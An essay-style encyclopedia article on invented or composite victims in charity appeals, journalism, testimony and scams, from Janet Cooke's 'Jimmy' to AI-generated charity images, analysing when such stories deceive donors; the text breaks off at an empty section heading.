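# Fabricated sympathetic victims in fundraising, scams and advocacy

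## What makes a victim fabricated

People who ask strangers for money, attention or political support often describe one person in trouble, such as a child with a name, an age and a particular misfortune. A fabricated sympathetic victim is a person like this who is partly or wholly made up. A writer can invent the whole person, merge several people's lives into one, put an actor's face on a true story, or give a real person a script. Charities, journalists, campaigners and scammers all did these things long before computers could help, some of them openly, and generative AI has since made it far cheaper.

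People tend to help one specific person more than unnamed or statistical people in equal need, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The everyday intuition is that a name and a face make a need feel like it belongs to someone in a way that a total doesn't. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes a 1968 example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people flood the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but hardly anyone reaches for a chequebook over a tax shortfall that will cause a few more deaths in Massachusetts hospitals. The paper's real example is Jessica McClure, who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987 at eighteen months old and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. However well the effect holds up in experiments, fundraisers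 act on it by presenting one person rather than a number, which gives anyone who lacks a suitable real person a motive to invent one.

Schelling's girl is herself an invention, and she deceives nobody. He introduces her with the word "Let", as a mathematician introduces a triangle.

### One girl, four uses

Another invented girl is "Amara, 7". Her father has died, and she walks two hours each morning to fetch water, so she has stopped going to school. A novelist writes a book about her. A charity that digs wells tells her story in a letter to donors and adds a sentence explaining that Amara stands for many children it works with. A second charity that does the same work sends the same letter without that sentence. A thief copies the letter onto a web page, adds a donation button and keeps the money.

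Four questions help sort these cases. Does the person exist? Did these events happen to her? Are the words and the plea hers? Does the help reach anyone like her?

In all four cases, Amara does not exist, nothing happened to her, and she never asked for anything. The cases differ in who gets help. Both charities dig wells for children in her position, the thief helps nobody, and the novelist never offered to. The two charity letters get the same answer to every question, but they differ in what their readers believe the answers to be. The questions establish the facts of a case, and whether the case is deceptive depends on how far the audience's beliefs depart from those facts.

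Most real appeals fall somewhere between Amara and a child speaking for herself. In *On nonprofit storytelling and the truthiness of fundraising mailers*, Sylvia (2017) described a range of practices in reply to a reader who wondered whether the stories in charity mail were true. At one end, people tell their own stories. In between, a staff member retells the story, sometimes changing the name and town, so that Susan from Cleveland becomes Sally from Columbus. At the other end, a writer combines the experiences of several real people into one character, called a composite.

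A stand-in is an actor, drawing or AI image that takes the place of a real person whose story the charity is telling. In a staged appeal, a real person performs scenes or words that someone else wrote. An invented victim, such as Amara, does not exist, and the story told about them happened to no particular person. A thief may also take a real person's photograph and attach a plea to it.

| Form | Does the person exist? | Did these events happen to them? | Are the words and plea theirs? | Does the help reach anyone like them? |
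|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person, changed name | Yes | Yes | Often, though staff may retell the story | It can |
| Composite | Several people do, but not this one | Yes, to different people | Not as one person's words | It can |
| Stand-in | Yes, behind someone else's face or nobody's | Yes | They can be | It can |
| Staged appeal | Yes | Sometimes; the scene is a performance | No | It can |
| Invented victim | No | No | No | It can reach others in the same need, or nobody |
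| Stolen photograph | Yes | Seldom as told | No | Almost never |

The column on help has few firm answers because a story's form does not determine where the money goes. Donors can be mistaken about this even when the child is real. The Fundraising Regulator, an independent body that oversees charity fundraising in most of the UK, distinguishes two kinds of sponsorship in its *Guidance for charitable institutions using child sponsorship* (2025). In direct sponsorship, the money benefits one particular child. In community sponsorship, the donor picks a child but the money goes into a pool for the child's community or project. Some schemes mix the two. The regulator found that most of the schemes it saw described as child sponsorship were community sponsorship. UK Fundraising's *Regulator to offer charities support on child sponsorship marketing* reported that the regulator had investigated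 the charity Penny Appeal, two of whose programmes invited donors to sponsor individual children and implied that the money was for that child alone. The regulator found five breaches of its code across three programmes.

### What counts as deception

Deception here means leading people to a false belief that matters to their choice to give, sign or believe.

Fabricating victims covers more than lying about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. For each of these conditions, philosophers have found ways to mislead without meeting it. For example, a beggar with no children might say that all his children need medical attention. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued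 in 1977 that if the beggar regards the sentence as neither true nor false, he is not lying, even though he is trying to deceive. Even if they are right about lying, he has invented victims and may collect money for them, so a useful definition of a fabricated victim must include his case.

A person can also deceive by saying nothing. Ethics Unwrapped's *Full Disclosure* (2022), a teaching case from the University of Texas, is a true story with names and situations changed, according to its publishers. Mary is answering a donor's questions about a shelter when the donor, Robert, says he is happy to help poor American citizens. The shelter's clients are immigrants without citizenship, but Mary does not correct him, and he gives her a large cheque for "hard-working Americans". Nobody has invented a victim, but Robert is wrong about whom he is helping, and he has made clear that it matters to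 him. Under the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), leaving out information counts as misleading a donor, as do inaccuracy and exaggeration.

The requirement that the belief should matter comes from consumer protection. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983), the American agency that polices advertising, says it looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be "material", meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC wrote this test for sellers and products, but it applies fairly easily to donors. To illustrate the reasonableness condition, the statement quotes an older ruling that a baker does not have to answer for the few people who may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Similarly, the novelist does not have to answer for a reader who writes to offer Amara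 a home.

The definition leaves out intent, although many philosophers hold that nobody deceives by accident. Intent matters for blame and for the legal tests of fraud, but a careless charity can mislead donors as thoroughly as a cynical one. *Photographs in Charity Appeals*, by the American charity monitor BBB Wise Giving Alliance, describes organisations that reuse a successful letter for years and unintentionally send out stale photographs, while readers assume that the child in the picture still looks like that. Other organisations illustrate an appeal for one earthquake with pictures of an earlier one. The people in those pictures and their suffering are real, but the donor is wrong about when and where the suffering happened.

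### Why fiction and marked illustration fall outside

Being strongly moved by a story does not show that someone has been deceived, since people cry over novels. The philosopher Colin Radford sets out a well-known puzzle about this in his half of Radford and Weston's *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?*. A man tells a drinking companion a harrowing story about his sister, enjoys the effect, and then reveals that he has no sister. The companion can no longer be distressed by the story, and may be embarrassed at having believed it. If the man had said beforehand that he was going to tell a story, the companion might have left, or might have stayed and been moved. Radford's puzzle is why anyone should be moved in that second case, knowing that nobody suffered.

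His observation about theatre audiences is more useful for Amara's case. They weep when Mercutio dies in *Romeo and Juliet* but do not climb on stage to stop it, whereas anyone who really thought a man was being killed there would try to do something. A novelist asks people only to read, so a reader who knows that Amara is a character knows all they need to know. A fundraiser asks people to act, and someone who falsely believes that Amara exists writes a cheque because of it.

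Even a novelist is lying, on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if they want the public to take the novel for a true story in disguise. The important thing is whether the audience understands that the story isn't a factual account, and a charity can make that clear as well as a novelist can. BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Storytelling in Charity Appeals* accepts "representative" stories that combine several incidents, provided that the charity clearly identifies them as such.

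Sylvia goes further and argues that a composite is true because it shows what several real people went through. That seems too generous, because a composite can be accurate in every part and still overstate how bad a single life is. If one child lost her father, another walks two hours for water and a third has left school, a girl with all three problems is worse off than any of them. Sylvia also holds that openings such as "Imagine if you were ..." tell readers that the person is not real. They may, if the letter stays hypothetical. But if the next paragraph moves to "Amara wakes at four" and the letter continues that way to the end, many readers will have forgotten that Amara is hypothetical.

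A picture's style can show viewers that it isn't a record of real events, or it can hide this. Jumbert, in *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering*, describes aid organisations that re-created scenes nobody had photographed and always told viewers that the scenes were staged. She also cites the widely shared "All Eyes on Rafah" image as an AI illustration that leaves little doubt about its origin. She worries about photorealistic images, which serve the same purpose as drawings but which viewers mistake for photographs of real events. In 2024, the nonprofit technology network NetHope responded to that worry with a code whose signatories agree not to publish any photorealistic AI images of vulnerable groups.

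### Two hard cases

Suppose a charity correctly writes that four in ten children in a district miss school to fetch water, then adds that Amara, a girl it invented, is one of them. Unless the letter says that she is an example, it is deceptive, even though one could argue that donors lose nothing because the need is real and their gifts will do what the charity promises. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, on the argument that advertisers would not pay to make claims they thought buyers ignored. By the same reasoning, a charity that adds an invented girl to a true statistic expects her to bring in gifts that the statistic alone would not. This verdict assumes that donors' belief in Amara affects their giving. If people who learned that she was invented gave just as much, the false belief would have made no difference to their giving, though it might still affect whether they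 trusted the next letter.

The other case is a true story with a changed name and a substitute photograph, both of which the charity admits in small print on the back. The changed name is easy to judge, since it protects the girl and hardly anyone gives because she is called Amara. Even so, the Fundraising Regulator's *Fundraising communications and advertising* requires UK fundraisers to make clear any detail they have altered in a case study, and to be able to show that the case represents a real situation.

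The photograph is a harder case because it depends on what the image adds to the story. A model of about the right age in a school uniform adds little. A model with wasted limbs implies that the real child was that ill, which is false if she never was. The note on the back will do little to correct this. BBB Wise Giving Alliance observes that recipients may skip the text of an appeal but "they all see the pictures", and the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading impression, because it judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves. A short caption beside the photograph would settle the matter.

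### What a generative model can supply

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text, pictures or recordings and produces new material of the same kind when a user describes what they want. Material is synthetic if it comes wholly or mostly from such a model. The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* mentions text, pictures, sounds and video among the things these models produce. Civil Society reported in *Regulator urges charities to publish AI fundraising policies amid bad actor fears* that the guidance came out the month after the new code took effect.

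For Amara, this means a portrait made without a camera, then more pictures of the same girl at the well, in a classroom and in a hospital bed. It also means video of her speaking in a child's voice with a suitable accent, and a different letter for every donor, mentioning their last gift. Donors can write to Amara or phone her, and software will answer as her immediately, for as long as they like. The regulator tells charities to monitor chatbots and telephone voicebots when no staff member is overseeing the conversation, and asks them to be particularly open about anything donors could mistake for a real person.

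Some of this merely makes old practices cheaper, but two things are new. The first is that an invented victim no longer needs a real person's face. The face used to come from a paid model or a stolen photograph, and the person pictured might one day recognise it and complain. Jumbert reports that some organisations defend AI images as a way of protecting "the real refugees", but the absence of a real person also protects a thief from discovery. The second is that the victim can hold a conversation, which alters the question of whose words these are. When a donor asks Amara how her mother is, the reply is a new false statement to one person, far removed from any note the charity printed in its first letter.

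The company that provides the model sees only a small part of this. The novelist who wants a cover, the two charities and the thief could all ask for a photograph of a seven-year-old girl beside a well and get much the same picture. A watermark (a hidden signal in the image) or a provenance record (signed data attached to the file) may let a viewer find out that a model made the picture. Neither one records whether Amara's readers knew that she was invented, or where their money went.

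## Invented and composite people in journalism, testimony and charity letters before AI

Writers made up people like Amara for decades before software could draw them. Journalism has the fullest record of this, because editors who catch a reporter inventing someone usually feel obliged to publish how it happened. Charities and campaigners rarely publish such accounts, so most of the evidence about their inventions comes from outsiders.

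### When composites were respectable

For much of the twentieth century, a good magazine writer could merge several people into one and keep his reputation. Joseph Mitchell, whom many later reporters took as a model, wrote portraits of obscure New Yorkers for the *New Yorker*. In 1942 he profiled Cockeye Johnny Nikanov, presenting him as a king of the city's gypsies. A couple of years later he began a series about Hugh G. Flood, an old man who frequented the Fulton Fish Market and ate almost nothing but seafood. The magazine labelled these pieces as profiles or reporting. Mitchell's biographer Thomas Kunkel discovered that Mitchell had made up both men with the consent of Harold Ross, the magazine's founding editor.

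Readers thought Flood was real and tried to find him. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a publisher wrote to ask whether the old man would consider an autobiography, and Mitchell replied, "I'm sorry, but I don't think Mr. Flood would be interested." In 1948 he collected the stories in a book and admitted in a note that Flood combined several old men from the market. He wrote that he had wanted the stories to be "truthful rather than factual". He never made the same admission to readers about Cockeye Johnny. The truth about Johnny emerged because a director wanted to turn his life into a musical, and Mitchell wrote to the magazine's lawyer in 1961 to protect his rights in the character. The New Republic quotes the letter, in which Mitchell explained that Johnny "does not exist in real life, and never did".

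Dickens's readers knew that Nicholas Nickleby was fictional, but Mitchell's readers believed in Mr. Flood. This weakens the defence offered by Mitchell's friend Philip Hamburger, who said it made no more difference whether there was a Mr. Flood than whether there was a Nicholas Nickleby. Kunkel's defence is better, because standards were looser then and Mitchell's editor knew what Mitchell was doing, unlike the editors of most later fabricators. Mitchell nonetheless seems to have been uneasy. When Ross suggested a final piece in which Flood would disappear, Mitchell was appalled at what it might do to his career. Still, Flood was not in trouble and Mitchell wanted nothing for him, so readers lost little by believing in him.

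In 1984 another *New Yorker* writer, Alastair Reid, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had created composite characters, scenes and conversations throughout his career at the magazine, which began in 1951. This time, after the Janet Cooke case in American journalism, the reaction was harsh. The Christian Science Monitor's *Factual reporting* described readers' surprise and dismay, and Time's *A New Yorker writer prompts a storm of criticism* said such inventions violated the ethics of the craft, even if they were faithful to what the reporter had observed.

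### Jimmy

On 28 September 1980, the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Cooke, a 26-year-old reporter, about an eight-year-old heroin addict she called Jimmy. She described his home, his mother, and the mother's lover, who injected the boy. Seven months later, Bill Green, the paper's ombudsman (a critic whom the paper employs but does not direct), reconstructed what had happened. According to Green (1981), in *The Players*, Cooke began with a general subject and had 145 pages of notes and two hours of taped interviews, much of it with social workers and drug counsellors. When she described this material to the city editor, Milton Coleman, she mentioned an eight-year-old addict. "That's the story," he told her. "Go after it. It's a front page story."

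She came back and said she couldn't find the boy, but a week later she said she had found another. Coleman let her promise the mother anonymity, and no editor asked for the family's full name or address. The managing editor, Howard Simons, had said, half in jest, that he did not want to know.

Readers rang the *Post* to ask what was being done for the boy, and 30 students at a school in Richmond signed a letter begging the police to find him. The police chief ordered a search of the city that lasted 17 days, and police were ready to pay up to $10,000 for information. The *Post* refused to name the boy because it had promised to protect its sources. Alyce Gullattee, who directed an institute for drug abuse at Howard University, told the paper that the search was keeping addicts away from treatment because they feared running into the police.

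Several of Cooke's colleagues doubted her from the start. Courtland Milloy, a reporter who drove around with her looking for a second child addict, noticed that she did not know the neighbourhood where Jimmy supposedly lived. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, her first editor at the paper, did not believe that a dealer would inject a child in front of a reporter. Coleman suspected that Milloy was jealous, and Bob Woodward, the editor in charge of local news, suspected the same of the doubters in general. Two apparent confirmations helped the editors dismiss the doubts. The mayor wrongly announced that the city knew the boy and was treating him. A Washington doctor also reassured Woodward by writing to the paper that the city was full of Jimmys and that he worked with them. The doctor may well have been right about the city, but his letter did not show that Cooke had met such a child.

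Cooke was caught because of false claims in her CV. In April 1981 she won a Pulitzer Prize. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fabulist Who Changed Journalism*, the judges had moved her entry into a different category to make sure she won. When the Associated Press sent out biographies of the winners, editors at her old newspaper in Toledo saw that hers did not match what they knew. She had claimed a degree from Vassar, where she had spent one year, and a master's degree she did not have. The *Post*'s executive editor, Ben Bradlee, tested her French and asked her for two words of Portuguese. Coleman then drove her to the street where Jimmy was supposed to live, and she could not pick out the house. Late that night she told another editor, "There is no Jimmy and no family," and said he was a composite.

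Jimmy was not a composite in the sense used here, because a composite's experiences happened to real people. When the editors finally read Cooke's notes, they found no interview with any child who used heroin. She was more accurate in her resignation letter, where she wrote that she had never encountered or interviewed an eight-year-old addict. Jimmy was an invented victim in a setting she had researched.

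Nobody defended the story, but people disagreed about how it had got past the editors. Bradlee said no system could protect a newspaper from a pathological liar. Green thought the system would have worked if anyone had used it, and he wanted editors to reject any story if the reporter would not tell them the sources. The dispute soon spread beyond the *Post*. Papers Past's *‘New journalism’ comes under strong attack*, a press report from that May, covers complaints about the feature that replaced Cooke's as Pulitzer winner and the resignation of a New York journalist over a story about British troops in Belfast. All three stories used the techniques of fiction, and critics had begun to treat composites and inventions as one problem.

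### Youssouf Malé

Michael Finkel's case is odder because he merged several people into one while correcting an exaggeration. In 2001 the *New York Times Magazine* sent him to the Ivory Coast to write about child slavery on cocoa plantations, the subject of a recent British documentary. Finkel (2005), in *The Journalist and the Murderer*, recalls visiting more than 25 plantations unannounced and talking to more than 60 workers from neighbouring countries. Almost all said they were at least 18, and none reported a bad beating. One young man, whom a campaigning group had produced for an interview, described a whipping that drew much blood. Finkel asked him to take off his shirt, and his back had no scar.

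Finkel came home wanting to write about poverty and how journalists and aid agencies had reinforced each other's mistakes. His editor, Ilena Silverman, was not keen on another article about media errors and suggested a close portrait of one labourer to show readers the line between slavery and poverty. Finkel knew he didn't have the material but said he could do it. He attributed details and quotations from several workers to one boy, Youssouf Malé, using the name of a real worker he had met. He then sent the magazine a photograph of a different boy, Madou Traoré, and said it showed Malé.

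In the article, published that November, Finkel suggested that Save the Children Canada, which was counselling trafficked children in Mali, might be addressing the wrong problem. The charity's staff found the real Malé in the countryside and learned that his life did not match the article. They also spotted the wrong photograph. The *Times* dismissed Finkel in February 2002 and told readers in an editors' note, quoted in Slate's *The Return of Michael Finkel* (2007), that he had built the article "around a composite character, with time sequences and certain other facts falsified". Finkel later apologised in a book. According to Poynter's *Disgraced NYT Mag writer Finkel apologizes to paper, readers*, he told an interviewer that his editors had never implied that he should break any rules, though perhaps that he should bend them. By 2007 he was writing a cover story for *National Geographic*.

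A writer for NYU Journalism suggested, in a defence Finkel himself did not press, that despite its inventions the article may have given the most accurate sense of plantation life yet to appear in print. That is possible, since Finkel seems to have looked harder than most. But readers had only his word for it, and after February 2002 they had good reason not to trust it. They also could not tell which of Malé's experiences were common and which belonged to one unlucky worker. If Finkel had simply reported that he had spoken to more than sixty workers and what they had told him, the article would have been duller but much harder to dismiss.

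### Ahmed and Alin

Claas Relotius, a prize-winning reporter for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, went further than Finkel by also drawing money from his readers. In 2016 he published a story about two Syrian children in Turkey. In the version that the Catalan weekly *El Temps* printed in three instalments, Relotius (2016) wrote that Ahmed and Alin were 10 and 11 when their parents died in Aleppo, and that they now supported themselves, Ahmed by collecting scrap and Alin by working in a clothing workshop. Some German readers wrote to ask how they could help.

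The magazine had no account for such gifts. AP's *German journalist in scandal says he didn't use donor money* summarises a statement by Relotius's lawyers, who said he therefore offered by email to collect the money in his own account and forward it, and kept up the pretence about the children in these emails. He also claimed in an anthology that he had helped the two find adoptive parents in Germany.

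His downfall came from a different article, a 2018 story about the border between the United States and Mexico, for which *Der Spiegel* paired him with Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter. Moreno did not believe Relotius's account of a vigilante group there, and he retraced the reporting on his own initiative until he could show that it was fiction. It took him weeks to persuade the editors. Fehrle recalls in *The Relotius Scandal* that people at the magazine attributed his accusations to competition and jealousy. Woodward had explained away Cooke's critics in the same way. *Der Spiegel* made the affair public on 19 December.

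The Turkish photographer who had worked on the story about the children could not read German and had not known what it contained. According to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star* (2018), he later said that the boy and girl Relotius had presented as orphaned siblings were not siblings, and that the boy was not an orphan and still lived in Turkey.

*Der Spiegel* filed a criminal complaint because it believed Relotius had kept the donations, and BBC's *Der Spiegel 'fake news' reporter could face charges* reported that he might be charged with embezzlement. His lawyers said he had received 7,000 euros, added 2,000 of his own and given it all to an aid group for refugee children in Iraq. The group, Diakonie Katastrophenhilfe, confirmed that the money had arrived in 2016. On this evidence, Relotius resembles the second charity in Amara's story more than the thief, because the money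 reached children in similar need, though not the ones his donors had chosen. He also promised to repay every donor.

### Nayirah

A witness tells her own story, and listeners judge it partly by who they think she is. On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, spoke to the Congressional Human Rights Caucus in Washington. Her surname was withheld on the grounds that it might endanger her family. She said she had seen Iraqi soldiers in a Kuwaiti hospital take 15 babies out of incubators and leave them on the cold floor to die. She was not under oath, because the caucus was an informal group of members of Congress rather than a committee.

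Her surname would have linked her to her father, Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. John MacArthur, the publisher of *Harper's Magazine*, disclosed the relationship in January 1992. The public relations firm Hill and Knowlton had arranged her appearance for a group called Citizens for a Free Kuwait, which got $11,852,229, almost all its money, from the Kuwaiti government, according to Stars and Stripes (1992). MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992) reports that the firm had tried various horror stories on focus groups, apparently found that the incubator story moved people most, and coached the girl.

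Hill and Knowlton called its work a normal information campaign and said it had no reason to doubt her. Rampton notes that one of the firm's staff, Lauri Fitz-Pegado, angrily denied coaching her. Even MacArthur conceded, in Green Left's *The company that brought you the Gulf War*, that nobody can prove the firm made the story up.

In March 1991, after Kuwait's liberation, the country's director of primary health care and his wife, who ran the maternity hospital, told ABC television that Iraqi soldiers had not taken the incubators. They said that 312 babies had died because no nurses had stayed to look after them, according to Reuters' *Doctors Reportedly Deny Iraqis Took Away Babies’ Incubators*. The human rights group Middle East Watch sent staff to Kuwaiti hospitals for 18 days. In February 1992, after a 16-month investigation, it announced that there was "no basis" for the allegation.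 People who had said they saw the killings had in fact heard of them from others, according to the Roanoke Times' *Rights Group Rejects Baby-Killing Reports* (1992).

By then the war was long over. According to *Human Rights and Wrongs* in the London Review of Books, President Bush had mentioned the incubators at least six times in the month before the bombing began. The Senate authorised the war by 52 votes to 47, a margin narrow enough that the story could have changed the result, though there is no way to find out whether it did.

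Nayirah was a real person whose identity was concealed, and the invented victims were the babies on the floor in her false story. Her supporters did not need invented victims to make a case against Iraq, because there was evidence of real abuses. Amnesty International's investigators, who went to Kuwait in April 1991, could not confirm the incubator deaths but did confirm the overall accuracy of their earlier report on Iraqi abuses, according to Boyle's *Amnesty reports torture, killings in Kuwait*. Middle East Watch also dismissed the incubator story but held the occupiers responsible for many other atrocities.

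### Rigoberta Menchú and Amina Arraf

Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya woman from Guatemala, told her life story in 1982 to the anthropologist Elisabeth Burgos-Debray, who published it as a book. In the book, Menchú describes soldiers killing members of her family. She became the best-known spokeswoman for Guatemala's Maya and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1992.

The anthropologist David Stoll interviewed people from Menchú's home area and argued in *Rigoberta Menchú and the Story of All Poor Guatemalans* (1999) that she had told other people's experiences as her own. She had said that she never went to school, but nuns had taught her for several years. She had also described watching soldiers burn her brother alive. Stoll agreed that the army had killed him, but his informants said that it had not happened that way and that the family had not been there. Larry Rohter, a *New York Times* reporter,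 heard much the same in Guatemala.

Menchú had already offered an answer on the first page of the book: "My story is the story of all poor Guatemalans." Her defenders pointed out that she was working in a Latin American form called *testimonio*, in which a narrator speaks for a community, and that critics were holding her to the rules of Western autobiography. This defense has some merit, since she told her readers more than Cooke or Finkel told theirs. But a reader can accept that she speaks for her people and still assume that she saw a killing she describes watching. Readers cannot tell from her opening statement which of the memories are her own.

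The Nobel committee did not reconsider Rigoberta Menchú's prize. In February 1999, a truth commission that the United Nations had helped set up attributed more than 90% of the abuses it had documented in Guatemala to the state and its allies, and found that most of the victims were Maya. The commission had collected thousands of testimonies, so its findings did not depend on hers.

Amina Arraf, the supposed author of the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, was entirely invented. In early 2011, as protests spread in Syria, journalists quoted her as a voice of the uprising. On 6 June someone posted in a cousin's name that armed men had seized her. Thousands of people joined campaigns for her release, and American officials began enquiries. None of her friends or interviewers turned out to have met her, and Jelena Lecic, a woman in London, recognised herself in Amina's photographs. Within a week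 Tom MacMaster, an American postgraduate student in Edinburgh, admitted that he had written everything, including the cousin's message.

MacMaster apologised but maintained that, although the voice was fictional, "the facts on this blog are true". Gay activists in Syria were furious. They said he had put real people at risk, including those who had gone looking for Amina, and had made it easier for the authorities to discredit them. Some of these activists wrote under false names themselves because they could suffer for what they wrote, a risk that MacMaster, a student in Scotland, did not face.

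### The pupils of St. Joseph's

In November 2014, CNN reported on the fundraising letters of St. Joseph's Indian School, a Catholic boarding school for Native American children in South Dakota. The school sent millions of letters and raised more than $50 million a year. One letter, written in the name of an invented pupil called Josh Little Bear, described a father who drank and hit him, a mother who had chosen drugs over him, and an unsafe home on the reservation. The school acknowledged that the name was fictitious but said the story was not, because it reflected the experiences of real children at the school.

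That defence could describe a letter based on what one boy told the staff, with his name changed to protect him. It could also describe a letter in which a copywriter took the drinking from one family, the drugs from another and the violence from a third. Few donors would mind the changed name, but a composite overstates what any one child went through. Nobody outside the school can tell which kind of letter they have received without seeing the file behind it.

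The letter is also in the first person and signed by a child, so he appears to be asking for something himself, and donors who answer may imagine him reading their reply. Native American critics had a separate complaint, that millions of Americans who knew no reservation families were learning about them from the worst case a fundraiser could find. That complaint would apply even if every word came from a real boy.

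Sometimes the charity itself may be deceived. In the 1990s, Christian groups raised money to buy slaves in Sudan and set them free. Nicholas Kristof of the *New York Times* wrote that there was evidence of trickery in many of these purchases, with false traders selling "make-believe slaves" (quoted in Jewish World Review's *Prejudicial journalism*). The Spectator's *The Great Slave Trade Scam* made a similar charge in 2001. Both pieces are opinion, and the groups rejected the accusation. If Kristof was right, the sellers staged the victims, and the donors and charities acted honestly.

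### The defence that it is true of many

Mitchell, MacMaster, Menchú's defenders, the school and Finkel's admirer all fell back on some version of the same argument. They said that the person may not exist, but many people like them do, and the audience has learned something true about the world. The argument is serious because the general problem was real in most of these cases. Washington had a heroin problem, Syrian children were working in Turkey, and Guatemala's army killed Maya villagers.

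One difficulty is that if a story is true of many people, the writer should be able to find one of them, and failing to find one is informative. After the story about Jimmy appeared, Coleman assigned six people to look for another child like him, on the theory that there must be others, and Green's long account includes no report that they succeeded. This does not prove that there were no such children, who would be hard to find in any case, but it suggests that eight-year-old addicts were rarer, or better hidden, than readers would have supposed. Finkel met no single labourer whose life matched the story his editor wanted, and the composite concealed this.

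To accept the argument, the audience must also trust the fabricator about the general facts, just after learning that he lied about specific ones. The argument is much stronger when someone else has established the general facts, as the truth commission did for Guatemala.

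## AI-made victims in campaigns by charities and the UN, and in court

When a fabricator said that many people like the victim existed, critics could ask why the fabricator had not found one. Charities that use generative AI answer that they could have found a real child but chose a generated face so that no real child had to appear in an appeal. Mitchell and Cooke had no answer as good. How convincing the charities' answer is depends on what each charity showed its audience and whether it could have protected the child in other ways.

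### Counting the images

The fullest count is in *Artificial Authenticity* (2026), by David Girling and Deborah Adesina of the University of East Anglia. It covers 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, the children's charity Plan International, the World Health Organization and WWF. Nearly 70% of the images imitated photographs. The most common themes were poverty (51 images, many of them showing children), the environment (35) and human rights (32). Captions identified 85% of the images as AI-made.

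That last figure probably overstates how often charities label synthetic images. The database could include only images already known to be synthetic, and a caption is the easiest way to know, so it would miss any unlabelled picture that passed for a photograph. It also leaves out ordinary photographs, so it can't be used to work out what share of charity pictures are synthetic.

The Saltways, a company run by Emma Bracegirdle that makes films for charities, surveyed 116 people and interviewed eleven communications staff. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports that more than half of those using AI images were not labelling them, and that smaller organisations in particular used them regularly. Charity Digital gives the share using AI images as 16.4%. If that is a share of the 116 respondents, it comes to 19 people, of whom ten or eleven were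 not labelling the images. This is thin evidence, but staff could report AI images that outsiders might never have spotted.

Girling and Adesina also read more than 400 public comments on social media threads where people had shared the images, according to Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026). In 141 comments, people argued about the ethics of AI or whether the images were authentic, and in another 122 they criticised the technical quality. Only 80 dealt with the cause. Labels did not prevent a backlash, but when a charity had not labelled its images, commenters talked almost entirely about whether the pictures were real.

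Girling and Adesina conclude that people stop discussing the cause when a charity uses AI. They may be right, but they had no matching set of comments on ordinary charity photographs, where people may also talk about something other than famine. A thread that starts by asking whether a picture is fake will mostly get replies about that. The commenters may not be donors, and donors can give without commenting, so the study cannot show whether the images raised or lowered donations. Girling's warning that charities could lose more in trust than they gain in efficiency is a prediction.

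Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has made a separate collection of more than 100 AI images of extreme poverty. Individuals and aid organisations had used them in social media campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. The images he showed the Guardian included children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek (Down, 2025, *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*). "Poverty porn" is an older term for pictures that turn poor people into objects of pity. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025), a two-page comment in the *Lancet Global Health*, calls the AI version "poverty porn 2.0".

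A collection like this shows what such images look like, but not how typical they are. Alenichev told the Guardian that their prevalence is hard to measure. Still, they look like a step backwards, because charities had spent years moving away from images of weeping children. In an earlier University of East Anglia study of 541 images from charity adverts, children made up 21% of the people shown, down from 42% in 2005/6, and the researchers judged 11% of the images pitiful or shocking.

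Insiders disagree about how far the practice has spread. Noah Arnold of Fairpicture, a Swiss organisation that promotes ethical photography, told the Guardian: "All over the place, people are using it." Most of the humanitarian staff who spoke to Jumbert over eighteen months said they intended never to use artificial images. Both could be true, since small charities are the most likely to lack a photographer, and the agencies most likely to have a position on such images are large ones with press offices.

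### Charity Right's test

Charity Right, which is based in Bradford and pays for school meals in poor countries, ran adverts on Reddit during Ramadan in 2023. For each country it used one message with two sets of pictures, one taken by its own staff and the other made with the image generator Midjourney. The charity wrote in *AI vs Team* (2023) that it had expected some people to see the generated pictures as fakery, but had left them unlabelled because a label might have affected the results.

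Reddit users noticed that one child had eyes of two colours, a young girl had a moustache, and a hand was missing a finger, according to PetaPixel's *Charity Allegedly Uses AI Images in Advertisements* (2023). The charity later said it had left some mistakes in on purpose. One user asked how anyone could believe that donations fed hungry children if the charity couldn't produce a photograph of one. The question resembles the earlier one about why nobody had found a real Jimmy, but here the suspicion was wrong, because Charity Right had plenty of photographs of children it fed and was using them in the other half of the same test.

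People clicked on the charity's real photographs about 1.6 times as often as on its AI adverts. The AI adverts got 723 clicks from 486,901 showings (0.15%), and the real photographs got 815 clicks from 342,247 showings (0.24%). The charity printed the correct rate for the photographs but gave 0.21% for the AI adverts, which doesn't match its own counts and makes the difference look smaller.

A later account makes this less clear. In *Charity Right*, a case study on a fundraisers' website, Abbas (2025) wrote that both kinds of picture raised almost identical revenue and that the AI images saved a great deal of money. He gave no sums, and he said the test ran on Meta's platforms, not Reddit, so the two accounts may describe different campaigns. In either case, advertising software chose who saw which picture, so the two audiences may have differed in other ways too.

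The charity also wanted faces whose emotions matched its message, and it remarked that real children cannot switch between happy and sad when a photographer asks. An image generator lets the charity choose how sad a child looks, whereas a camera crew that visits a school at lunchtime may come home with pictures of children laughing.

Charity Right did what the second charity did with Amara. It raised money for meals for real children by describing children in the same position who did not exist, and readers did not know they were invented.

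### Amnesty's protester and Plan's bride

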